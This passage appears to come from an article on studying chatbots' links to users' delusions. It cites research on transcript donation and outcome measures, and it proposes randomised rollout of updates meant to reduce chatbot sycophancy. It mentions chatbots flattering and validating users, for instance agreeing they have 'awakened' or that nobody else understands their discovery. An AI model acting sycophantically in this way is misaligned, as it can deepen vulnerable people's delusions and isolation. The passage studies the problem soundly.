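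The words in a log are not enough to diagnose the writer either, because similar language can reflect very different states of mind, as Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *JMIR Mental Health*. Someone who tells a chatbot that it has awakened may be deluded, writing fiction or joking. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to measure what happens to people after a conversation, including their certainty, openness to contrary evidence, desire to continue and sleep. They also propose that patients donate their transcripts, with consent, for researchers to link to their health records. That would show whether a change in the conversation came before or after the first symptoms, which is usually unclear from published logs.

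Companies could provide stronger evidence of cause without exposing anyone to extra risk. They already release updates to some users before others. When an update is meant to reduce sycophancy, they could randomly choose who gets it first, then compare how often people in each group talk to the chatbot through the night or tell it that nobody else understands their discovery. If these behaviors were less common in the group that got the update first, the reduction in sycophancy would be the likely cause, provided that the update changed little else.
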